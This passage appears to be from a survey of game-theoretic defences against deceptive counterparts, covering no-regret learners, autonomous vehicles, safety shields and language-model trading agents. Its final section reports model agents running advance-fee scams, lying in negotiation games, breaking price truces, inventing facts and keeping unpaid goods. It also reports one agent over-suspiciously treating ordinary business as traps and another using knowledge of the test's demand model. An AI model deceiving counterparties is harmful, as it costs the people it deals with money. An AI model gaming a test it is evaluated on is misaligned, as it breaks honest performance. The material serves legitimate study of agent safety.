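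Deng and colleagues also prove that the environment can't beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin in a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. A purely hostile environment therefore has little to gain from this kind of steering. The danger arises when the players' interests partly coincide, which is also when adapting to the environment could help the most.

The best-known defense uses a stricter standard, swap regret. It measures, for each action, how much more the controller would have earned by replacing that action with another every time it played it. In the example, replacing Right with Middle would have gained about 495, so the controller's swap regret is large. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that a no-swap-regret learner in effect keeps a separate record for each action it plays. When it switches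 to Right, it starts a new record in which Middle earns 1 per round and Right earns 0, so it soon moves to Middle.

Deng and colleagues prove that the environment can't beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting margin against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the controller plays a given action, that action must be close to a best response to the environment's average play in those rounds. The environment therefore gains little more in those rounds than it could by committing to that average. A standard construction turns any no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one, so this protection is widely available.

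However, the environment's advantage may fade very slowly, as Hartline points out. Games with private information or several moves per round also require stronger conditions. Minimizing full swap regret is intractable in such games, but the 2026 paper *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* reports that "profile swap regret" can be minimized efficiently and that doing so is enough to prevent manipulation.

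A group of learners may also be open to manipulation even if each learner would be safe alone. In *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) give the example of sellers who use pricing algorithms in a marketplace whose owner wants to profit from them. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers jointly, because they can't coordinate their random choices. Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that prevent this, but the sellers must compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can prevent this manipulation in all games.

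Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, a deceiver has no efficient method that always finds a nearly optimal way to steer a mean-based learner. This is weak protection, because a deceiver can profit without playing optimally, for example by switching from Top to Bottom halfway through, which takes no computation.

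### What suspicion costs

A controller can avoid all these deceptions by never relying on anyone, but it can then do worse than one that is sometimes deceived. In the two-round example with L = 10, a fifth of occupants are hostile, and all of them pretend to cooperate in round one and betray the robot in round two. A robot that relies on the occupant in both rounds has an expected total of 7, whereas one that always plays safe gets 0. The budget rule for safe exploitation would also keep the robot at 0, since it starts with nothing to risk.

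The case for trust is stronger when the stakes are equal. In the 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma, a controller that cooperates with a pretender for 928 rounds gains 928 from those rounds and loses 1 in the round when it is betrayed. A controller that defects from the start because the environment might be pretending gives up almost all of this gain.

If the game has no known last round, a selfish environment may never betray the controller. Suppose that another round follows each one with probability γ, and that the controller stops cooperating for good after a betrayal. The environment expects 1/(1 − γ) from cooperating for as long as the game lasts and 1.5 from betraying the controller now, so it does better by cooperating whenever γ is above one third. An environment that must cooperate forever to hide its selfishness is as good for the controller as a sincere cooperator, so the controller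 has no reason to expose it. But if a betrayal in some round would bring the environment 100, it will keep cooperating only if γ is at least 0.99.

Deception can even help the controller. In their paper on imitation, Gan and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma in which the controller moves first. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The controller would normally defect because it expects the environment to exploit cooperation. If the environment pretends to like mutual cooperation more than it does, the controller commits to cooperating, and both get −1 as long as the environment cooperates too. If the environment defects instead, it gets 0 and the controller gets −3.

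## Robots and vehicles that plan for being misled

A car that misjudges a pedestrian may not be able to recover from the mistake, as a player in a repeated game often can after trusting the wrong opponent. But physics limits what a person can do in the next few seconds, so the car's designer can model the arena and compute what the car can enforce in it. A car that prepares for everything physically possible may hardly move, though. To make progress, it has to watch the person and predict what they are likely to do, and the person can then act to mislead it.

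### Belief as part of the position

Many safety methods plan a maneuver as if the car would learn nothing more about the person while carrying it out. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, instead make the car's belief about the person part of the position. In their main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road and doesn't know whether this is a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can walk either way across the road at up to 2 meters per second. A rider can travel at up to 8 meters per second, but only in one direction. The method works as follows:

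1. The designer lists the types of person and the moves open to each type.
2. The car assigns a probability to each type and updates it after every observation, for example by Bayes' rule.
3. A position z of the game consists of the physical situation and these probabilities, so each move by the person changes both.
4. In each position, the person may make any move open to a type whose probability is at least a threshold ε, such as 0.2. The car sets the other types aside, but brings a type back as soon as its probability reaches the threshold again.
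5. An algorithm solves this game on the assumption that the person makes the worst of the allowed moves.

Leaving out random disturbances, the value of a position is

V(z) = min{ g(z), max{ ℓ(z), max over u of min over d of V(z′) } }

where u is the car's move, d is a move allowed to the person, and z′ is the position that results. The term g(z) is negative if the car has hit the person or left the road, and ℓ(z) is at least 0 if the car has reached its target. From any position where V(z) is at least 0, the car can force a safe arrival.

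Suppose the car assigns a 10% probability to the person being a rider. It then plans for a top speed of 2 meters per second, but it also prepares for the possibility that the person is a rider in disguise. Under the rules of the game, such a rider must first do something that raises the probability to 20%, and the car has already checked that it could still brake or swerve at that point.

The person can also try to hide their type from the car. The car uses the midpoint of each type's speed range as its typical speed, which is 0 for a pedestrian and 4 meters per second for a rider. Someone moving at 2 meters per second in the rider's direction fits both types equally well, so the movement doesn't help the car tell them apart. In one simulated run, the person tried to hide their type by alternating between the two kinds of movement. The car swerved left, and the person responded by moving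 in the direction that only a pedestrian can go. Once the car had identified the person as a pedestrian, it turned right and passed safely in front.

The guarantee depends on the person never making a move that only a type below the threshold could make, an assumption Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis. When the car sets the rider's moves aside, it therefore relies on its own inference. With a threshold of 0, it would always guard against every type, and its observations would make no difference.

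### What planning for deception gains and risks

Hu and colleagues compared their planner with three others. An optimistic planner acts on the most likely type. A contingency planner guards against every type above the threshold, but doesn't plan for how its beliefs will change. A robust planner ignores learning and always guards against every type.

In a simplified game with five state variables, the researchers could compute all four strategies almost exactly. They ran 1,000 trials with people who kept to the inference hypothesis, and then repeated them with people who broke it by making moves from types as unlikely as 5%:

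| Planner | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.5 s | 16.4% |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.2 s | 3.7% |
| Robust | 0% | 6.3 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.7 s | 3.3% |

The full version has 18 state variables, including nine possible destinations for the person. That is too many for an exact solution, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is the share of trials that ended in failure. The second also counts trials in which the car ran out of time after 10 seconds.

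| Person's behavior | Optimistic | Robust | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, hypothesis holds | 40.7% / 40.7% | 22.3% / 84.6% | 5.7% / 5.9% |
| Deceptive, hypothesis broken | 62.5% / 62.5% | 8.1% / 84.4% | 36.4% / 36.4% |
| Hostile, but ignores the car's beliefs | 5.2% / 5.2% | 7.4% / 81.2% | 1.0% / 1.5% |
| Heads for a destination, with some noise | 10.3% / 10.3% | 5.2% / 54.5% | 0.5% / 0.7% |

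Because it always guards against deception, the robust planner failed to finish more than half of the trials even with an ordinary pedestrian. Its collisions presumably come from the approximate solution, because it had none in the smaller game. The Deception Game planner did best in three of the four cases, but it failed more than four times as often as the robust planner when the deceiver broke the hypothesis. It had discarded moves that the deceiver could still make, so it was as vulnerable as any controller whose arena omits possible moves.

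Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measured how much the car's safety depends on the hypothesis that the person won't make a move the car has ruled out. In 20,000 simulated runs against one hostile policy, the car failed 438 times. The person made a ruled-out move in 475 of the runs, and the car failed in 338 of those. Its failure rate was 71% in these runs and 0.5% in the rest.

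Hu then trained a classifier to predict from the starting position whether the inference would fail. The car uses it to reject about 5% of starting positions, in which case it either hands control to a human driver or switches to a more cautious planner. Among the accepted positions, failures fell to 107 in 20,000. The safety level Hu could statistically certify rose from 97.3% to 99.2%.

This certificate covers only the policy used in the test. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause fewer failures, which is plausible. But a cleverer deceiver might cause more failures, as new adversaries did against the defended Go programs.

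### Shields

A designer can also make safety independent of any forecast about other people. A shield is a component that lets a learned policy act freely until its next action would leave the region where safety can still be enforced. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain how to compute one in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The algorithm works backward, as it does for other winning regions, but it starts with the unsafe positions, such as collisions, and adds those from which the environment can force the system into an unsafe position. The remaining positions form the winning region. The shield then either gives the policy a list of actions that stay in this region or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one.

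Within the region, the policy can act on any forecast, however naive. If it relies on another driver giving way and the driver doesn't, the shield still has a safe response. As in the safe way to learn described earlier, the controller uses its experience only to choose among strategies with the same guarantee.

Könighofer and colleagues demonstrated this with a delivery drone and a second drone that they modeled as trying to collide with it. The shielded learner never crashed, even during training, and learned the delivery task much faster than an unshielded learner. In a similar test in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the unshielded learner never learned to avoid an adversary and earned little reward. The shielded learner only had to learn its task because the shield already handled the worst case.

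When no action is safe in the worst case, the shield must allow some risk. A common rule permits an action if the agent could still keep the total risk within a limit by acting safely from then on. Könighofer and colleagues point out that this rule can let the total risk exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a crash over four steps, and one tempting action carries a 10% risk each time. The shield permits the action at every step because the agent could avoid it afterward. An agent that takes it all four times has a 34% chance of crashing. An opponent who can keep making the risky action attractive could exploit this.

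A shield also depends on an accurate model. It can't prevent a collision if the vision system mistakes a cyclist for a signpost. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the model's probabilities from samples and builds a shield that is safe with high confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the shield as new data arrives, but this involves a trade-off between safety and exploration. Estimated probabilities work better for wind or slippery floors than for people, who can change their behavior once the robot has learned it.

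### Why safety doesn't bring progress

A shield protects an optimistic robot only from the kinds of harm it covers. A shield against collisions, for example, doesn't stop a robot from waiting forever. In the corridor game, it also lets the robot enter the lobby, where the occupant can strand it without a collision. The designer could classify the lobby as unsafe, but the robot would then have to give up the efficient route even when the occupant is helpful.

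*Strategy templates* help a shield enforce progress as well. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, describe infinitely many winning strategies at once by means of three kinds of rules:

- The controller never makes an unsafe move.
- It makes a "co-live" move only finitely many times.
- If it keeps returning to positions where a "live group" of moves starts, it must keep making moves from that group.

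Every strategy that follows a winning template wins. Computing a template has the same worst-case complexity as computing a single strategy by the standard method. If a motor fails and one move becomes impossible, the controller can often switch to another move from the same live group without solving the game again.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses these templates to shield learned policies that choose actions at random. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to 0. It makes a co-live action less likely each time the policy takes it, and makes the actions in a live group more likely each time the policy passes them up. A parameter γ controls how fast these probabilities change, and the operator can adjust it during a run.

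For example, suppose a robot's learned policy stays in the kitchen 99% of the time and drives at the door 1% of the time. With γ = 0.1, the probability that it drives at the door rises to about 50% after ten missed opportunities. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a chosen minimum. If that minimum is 10%, the robot must drive at the door after about 90 missed opportunities.

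Anand and colleagues tested the method on a simulated lunar lander whose policy had learned to land safely, but not on any particular spot. Across 200 starting conditions, the lander reached its pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with an ordinary safety shield, and 87% with the new shield. The new shield came without a formal guarantee because it used a crude 60-by-60 grid that ignored the lander's speed. Computing a shield took about an hour for a cooking game with an exact model of up to 2.2 million states.

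Even this kind of shield can't force progress that the environment can prevent. In the four-position apartment, the robot has no winning strategy against a hostile occupant, so no template can provide one. Anand and colleagues also let the designer model the environment as random. If the occupant leaves the door open with some fixed probability at each attempt, a robot that keeps trying gets in with probability 1. This guarantee fails if the occupant deliberately shuts the door every time.

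The safety part of the guarantee still holds with such an occupant. A crash happens after finitely many moves, so any sequence of the occupant's moves that could cause one has a positive probability under the chance model, and the shield blocks the robot's part in it. Endless refusal has probability 0 under that model, so the shield doesn't guard against it. A robot can therefore treat people as helpful but unreliable without endangering its safety, as long as the model includes every move they can make.

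### How people treat cautious vehicles

On the road, a reliable safety guarantee may slow a car down. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing before a car and loses 1,000 in a collision. Waiting is better if the chance that the car won't stop is more than about one in a thousand. If pedestrians know that the car always stops, they have no reason to wait. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) credits this argument to Millard-Ball, who predicted that people would widely exploit cars that always yield.

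Encounters of this kind resemble the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but both lose most if neither does. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) tested this comparison with a physical vehicle under controlled conditions. The pedestrians' tendency to yield followed the S-shaped curve that a step-by-step version of the game predicts. This result supports the model but doesn't show that people take advantage of a car because they know it is cautious.

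The paper on cut-in gaps summarizes more direct evidence from a field experiment by Soni and colleagues. Participants accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when dealing with an autonomous vehicle, and the researchers attributed this to the vehicle's defensive driving. Two other studies that the paper summarizes also found that people follow autonomous vehicles more closely. However, following distance alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since drivers may find these vehicles predictable.

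*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) compared how human drivers responded to autonomous cars with different rules for yielding. In one intersection scenario, drivers accelerated early when the autonomous car yielded, but gave way when it didn't. In another, where the autonomous car entered the intersection first, drivers braked for the yielding car when it was close. So the effect of a cautious policy depends on the situation.

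A car could try to avoid exploitation by acting more assertively than it is, but people may learn to ignore this. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) used a simulator to test cars designed to make human drivers slow down. Across three scenarios, online participants passed the car more often in their last encounter than in their first (p < 0.001). In a separate test, 30 in-person drivers also got farther along the road by the end. The researchers acknowledge that some of this change may reflect practice with the simulator.

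Expecting others to cooperate can do more serious harm. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system. When it had the right of way, it reacted to aggressive vehicles approaching from lower-priority lanes only once they had entered its path. This led to multiple crashes, including one in a roundabout. The software relied on other drivers to obey a traffic rule, although their approach already showed that they might not. Since these crashes happened in testing, they don't show how often such crashes happen on public roads.

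## How language-model agents fare with counterparts that may be pretending

Language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each message or action, now buy, sell and negotiate for people by exchanging text. In the terms of the synthesis game, the agent is the controller, and the people and other agents it deals with are its environment. A car's designer can work out how far a pedestrian could move in the next two seconds, but nobody can list everything a stranger might write in a chat. Recent experiments have tested these agents both as deceivers and as targets of deception, and found losses from distrust as well as from trust.

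### Paying before the goods arrive

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a common online scam in which a seller offers a free item, charges for delivery in advance and never delivers. Ten current models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same model playing the buyer. The seller's instructions, which didn't mention a scam, were to get the buyer to send $70 for the delivery of a free patio set, or $35 at once and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated.

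The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations. In 196 others, the seller refused to continue or broke off to warn the buyer. Leaving out those 196, the outcome depended heavily on how trusting Squire had told the buyer to be. The percentages cover the other 1,004 conversations, including the 737 that ended in payment:

| Buyer | What it wants before paying | Paid in advance | Agreed to pay only on delivery | Walked away |
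|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | An account to pay into | 89% | 10% | 0% |
| Progressive | Also a delivery time and stable terms | 87% | 12% | 0% |
| Cautious | Also something that lowers the risk, such as a split payment | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Guarded | A sign that it could find the seller again | 21% | 47% | 31% |

The cautious buyer almost always paid after the seller offered to split the fee. Splitting halved the possible loss, but the buyer still relied on the seller for the first $35.

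The guarded buyer resisted much better, but its rule let it pay a seller who gave a name or phone number. A phone number looked like a concession, but the buyer could not call it or use it to enforce anything. Kimi K3 invented a number in 16 conversations with this buyer and received the money in all 16.

Payment on delivery protected the buyer. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to it in 85 of their 90 conversations with the guarded buyer. A determined swindler would gain nothing by agreeing and an honest seller gives up little, so the buyer can ask for payment on delivery without first judging the seller's character.

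Even access to the seller's private reasoning might not have helped the buyer. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but took the money anyway. In one of them, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver, and a buyer who read that reasoning would have been reassured.

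These percentages don't predict how often agents would fall for the scam outside the test, because Squire's instructions set the buyers' level of trust and told them they were in a simulation. The experiment included no honest sellers, so it can't show how many good deals the guarded buyer's rule would make it miss. Since each model played both sides, a high payment rate could come from a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer.

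### Doubting an honest warning

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, measured what happened when agents doubted the truth. Four agents had to choose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, which gave 2 points to an agent alone, 1 point each to two agents and nothing to a larger group. The fourth was a "death room", where each visitor lost 1 point. One agent knew which room this was, and the others didn't know that anyone knew. The agents had 35 seconds to talk and another 35 to commit to a room.

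Casey and colleagues tested eight frontier models in 392 games. The informed agent acted deceptively in 73% of them, under a broad definition of deception that includes keeping quiet. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models were no more honest than less capable ones in the same family.

In the 79 games in which the informed agent acted honestly, the others often challenged its warning. Of the agents that voiced doubt, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. This difference doesn't prove that doubt caused the harm, since some models may both doubt more and play worse. But several individual models did much worse when they voiced doubt. Grok 4.6, for example, entered the death room 92% of the time after voicing doubt and 39% otherwise.

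A short calculation suggests that doubt was a poor policy here. An agent that picks a room at random has a 25% chance of picking the death room. Suppose it instead avoids the room named in a warning and picks one of the other three at random. If the warning is true with probability q, the risk becomes

(1 − q) / 3

If a warning is true with probability q, following it lowers the agent's risk below 25% whenever q is above 25%. Leaving aside the competition for food, an agent should therefore follow any warning that is more reliable than a random guess. A false warning raises its risk only from 25% to 33%, while a true one removes the risk. The agent still relies on the warning, but it stands to lose much less than it could gain.

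In another version, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, but did not identify that agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. When the informed agent was honest, the share of games in which someone entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%. But the number of games with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Telling agents that someone holds a relevant fact worked better than leaving them to judge an unexpected warning, although it also gave some models a reason to lie.

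Agents can also distrust the wrong message. Developers train them to distrust text that tries to change their instructions, because attackers plant such text in web pages and messages. In Squire's experiment, buyers played by Meta's Muse model mistook safety warnings for such attacks in 35 conversations. In one, the seller told the buyer not to send money. The buyer dismissed the warning, the seller returned to its sales pitch, and the buyer paid.

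An agent that suspects everyone may miss out on ordinary business. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the testing company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The simulation includes adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customer complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it finished 12th. Some of its suspicions were correct, and weak bargaining may explain part of the result.

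Better use of evidence can reduce losses without stopping trade. In the used-car market of *Agent Bazaar* (2026), twelve model buyers dealt with twelve sellers, some of which advertised poor cars as good ones. Dishonest sellers took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and 10–17% when there were nine. Between those two cases, the number of bids fell from about ten to six per step, which was partly sensible because only three honest sellers remained. But the buyers didn't systematically use the sellers' ratings, which stayed nearly perfect for honest sellers and fell to 0.4–0.5 for dishonest ones. In a test with six dishonest sellers, a program that guided the buyers' decisions cut the dishonest sellers' share of revenue by about 30% with little change in trading volume.

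### What newer models have and haven't fixed

Capable models resist some simple tricks that fool weaker ones. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents choose among simulated restaurants and contractors, each with its own agent. Some businesses put fake awards, fake reviews, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and hidden instructions often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

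Every model in the marketplace had a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. The customers' agents accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never chose the third. A business could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by offering a better product. In one restaurant test, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 also reduced the benefit to customers, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

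Anthropic tested its model Claude in a real shop in its offices. In the first phase, staff talked the shop agent into selling goods at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that newer models, better tools and fixed procedures made most later weeks profitable. One of these procedures required the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer.

The shop agent was still easy to mislead with claims it hadn't checked. During a vote on a name for the shop's new supervisor agent, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one suggestion. The agent accepted this without evidence and later announced that another employee had become the actual chief executive. When Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, they persuaded the agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The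 AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

The supervisor agent was supposed to prevent such generosity. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was introduced, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. A second agent adds little protection if the same arguments persuade both, and Anthropic says the supervisor ran on the same model as the shop agent and shared many of its blind spots.

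Newer models also deceive their counterparts. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models bargained while one or both sides held private information. The informed agents consistently misled the others, usually by withholding facts or wording them selectively. The uninformed agents were generally more credulous than neutral on the study's scale.

GPT-5.6 Sol feigned cooperation in a version of Vending-Bench where models run competing vending machines. It persuaded its rivals to agree on a minimum price and immediately undercut them, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 such truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. Any rival that kept its price up relied on a promise that the other side could break without penalty. However,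 these truces were price-fixing, so customers benefited when they failed.

The next models didn't form such agreements, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and denied terms it had accepted. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. It finished with an average of $14,428, compared with $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5. A supplier that ships before being paid is as exposed to these agents as Squire's buyers were to their sellers.

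### The five assumptions in a conversation

A feigned mistake can't harm an adaptive controller if five assumptions hold, but all five can fail when an agent acts on what its counterpart writes.

The arena must include every move the environment can make, but in conversation the counterpart can propose something nobody expected. An Anthropic employee offered to buy onions from the shop in January at a price fixed in advance, and both shop agents were ready to agree until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a vast agent economy with few barriers between it and the human economy, which would make a complete list of moves even harder to write. Actions are easier to list than messages, though. Agents in Bansal and colleagues' marketplace can only search, send text, propose an order,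 pay and receive messages, so no money moves until the agent pays, however persuasive the text is.

The controller must also know its true position, and text can misrepresent it. An invented phone number can mislead an agent in the same way as a bedroom sign on a closet door. Agents can also misjudge true statements. Casey and colleagues used two methods to make an open model more honest, and both versions behaved honestly in more than 90% of games. Only 4% of the other agents questioned the warnings from one version, which were longer, while 37% questioned the shorter warnings from the other. The wording is a likely cause of this difference, which the truth of the warnings does not explain.

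A guarantee is useful only if the specification captures what the person wants. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each, and agents then traded the employees' belongings without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. Its instructions left out a fact that a person would have considered obvious, though nobody had deceived it. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) used books to measure how well agents knew their owners' preferences. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic found that this lack of information limited the market more than the agents' trading did.

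The agent also has to estimate what a deal is worth, and its owner may not notice a bad estimate. In Project Deal, Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were large relative to the median price of $12. Yet the owners rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was balanced. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices.

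Finally, either side can use what it learned before the current interaction. Anthropic's staff had months to learn which arguments worked on the shop agent. An attacker can also practice on one copy of a model and use the successful arguments on another, much as the Go adversaries trained against a frozen program. On the agent's side, Fable 5.2 referred in its messages to a paper that described how the vending simulation calculates demand, so it brought information about the test into the game.

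A designer can often repair these assumptions for the few steps in which money or goods change hands, but not for everything an agent might discuss.

### A purchase with and without escrow

Suppose an agent has to buy a laptop that is worth $500 to the agent's owner. A reliable shop sells one for $450, so the agent can guarantee a gain of $50. A private seller offers the same laptop for $300 and promises to send it after payment.

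If the agent pays in advance and the laptop arrives, the gain is $200. If it never arrives, the agent loses $300 and then buys from the shop, for a total result of −$250. With a probability p of delivery, the expected gain is

200p − 250(1 − p) = 450p − 250

This exceeds the guaranteed $50 only if p is above two thirds. The agent needs to predict whether the seller will be honest, and the seller can try to influence that prediction through conversation.

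Now suppose the agent pays the $300 into escrow, where a third party holds the money until both sides meet agreed conditions. The seller pays the escrow fee, and the shop keeps its offer open. The seller sends the laptop to the escrow company, which tests it. If the laptop passes, the seller can no longer withdraw it. If it fails or never arrives, the company returns the money and the agent buys from the shop.

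Paying into escrow leaves the agent's enforceable value at $50, and the value rises to $200 when the laptop passes the test. The agent then has a secured gain and doesn't need to estimate p.

| Arrangement | Result if the seller delivers | Result if the seller doesn't | Better than the shop if the chance of delivery is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $300 in advance | $200 | −$250 | 67% |
| Pay $150 now and $150 on delivery | $200 | −$100 | 50% |
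| Escrow, agent pays a $10 fee | $190 | $40 | 7% |
| Escrow, seller pays the fee | $200 | $50 | 0% |

The split payment makes the offer more attractive but doesn't secure it. Even escrow can lower the worst result, from $50 to $40 if the agent has to pay a $10 fee that it can't recover. A strictly adaptive agent would therefore buy from the shop, although escrow is the better choice unless the seller is very unlikely to deliver. The designer can allow for this by letting the agent risk up to $10.

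If a swindler sends a good laptop to win the agent's trust, the agent still gets a good laptop for $300. The agent is in danger if the seller then suggests skipping escrow next time to save the fee, and it agrees because the last deal went well. The rule requiring escrow should therefore not depend on the agent's opinion of the seller.

Escrow also shifts some of the trust to the escrow company. The seller could recommend a fake company that keeps the money, so the designer should choose the company in advance. Checking one company is much easier than checking every seller. The secured gain also depends on how thorough the test is, since a laptop may start normally but have a worn-out battery. If the shop's offer could expire during the wait, putting the money into escrow would lower the enforceable value after all.

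Other arrangements secure gains similarly. Anthropic gave its shop agent a tool to collect payment before ordering goods, which protected it from customers who might not pay. This moved the risk to the customers, who now had to rely on the shop to deliver. An agent that receives code from another agent can test it in an isolated copy of the system and keep the old version to undo the change if needed. But the other agent may have written code that passes the tests and fails elsewhere.

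A legal rule can also give agents something closer to a guarantee, so that they rely less on a counterpart's goodwill. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied markets in which an expert, such as a mechanic, knows more than the consumer about which service is needed. In one version without a liability rule, model consumers never approached the experts unless the experts' instructions favored overall efficiency. When a rule made experts liable for inadequate service, all the consumers entered the market. Experts without instructions to care about others still overcharged when they could, because the rule covered the quality of the service but not its price.

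Penalties offer weaker protection. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) argues for incentives set by the marketplace because the marketplace's operator controls them directly. A reputation penalty can make honesty more profitable, but it doesn't return a deceived buyer's money.

### How much formal games can help

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, notes that traditional negotiation protocols assume rational, self-interested participants, whereas language models may respond to persuasion and framing. This difference could make these games a poor guide for a language-model agent in real dealings. For adaptive strategies, the problem is mainly on the controller's side, because the guarantee already covers an irrational environment but assumes that the controller keeps to its strategy. A clever message may persuade a language model to abandon its strategy.

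Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse with long-lived peers that have their own goals. An arena resembles the first situation, while many negotiations resemble the second. Anthropic also says it ran a real shop partly because simulations are of limited use in predicting how agents will behave.

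The formal approach is useful because it includes a check that the agents often miss. Squire found that sellers judged whether they themselves were being honest, and recommends that models assess what the other person stands to lose. A buyer can apply the same test to its own position by working out what it could still get if the seller stopped cooperating after the buyer's next action. This would have stopped the payment for the patio set, whether the seller was a swindler or a model that had written that it meant to deliver. It would also have allowed payment on delivery, so it doesn't require the agent to reject every stranger.

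A designer can use ordinary software instead of the language model to answer the question. The laptop purchase has only a few relevant positions: no money committed, money in escrow, test passed, money released, and money returned. A synthesis tool could solve this game and produce a shield that lets the model negotiate freely but blocks the release of money until the laptop passes the test. No reply from the seller could change this rule. A language model could even write the shield, as in *Natural Synthesis*, if a model checker verified it.

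Anthropic's shop had a manual version of a shield. Its agent couldn't use a payment interface and had to ask a person before buying anything. That check didn't stop the agent from giving discounts, because a discount requires no purchase. A synthesized shield would have to cover every action that can give away money or goods. The experiments by Squire and by Bansal and colleagues didn't test such a shield, so its value for these agents is an inference from the theory.

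A shield also can't secure help that consists only of information. The agents in the game with the death room couldn't test a room without entering it, and a warning can't be held in escrow, so they had to trust someone's word or guess. The sensible choice depended on how much they would lose if the warning were false.
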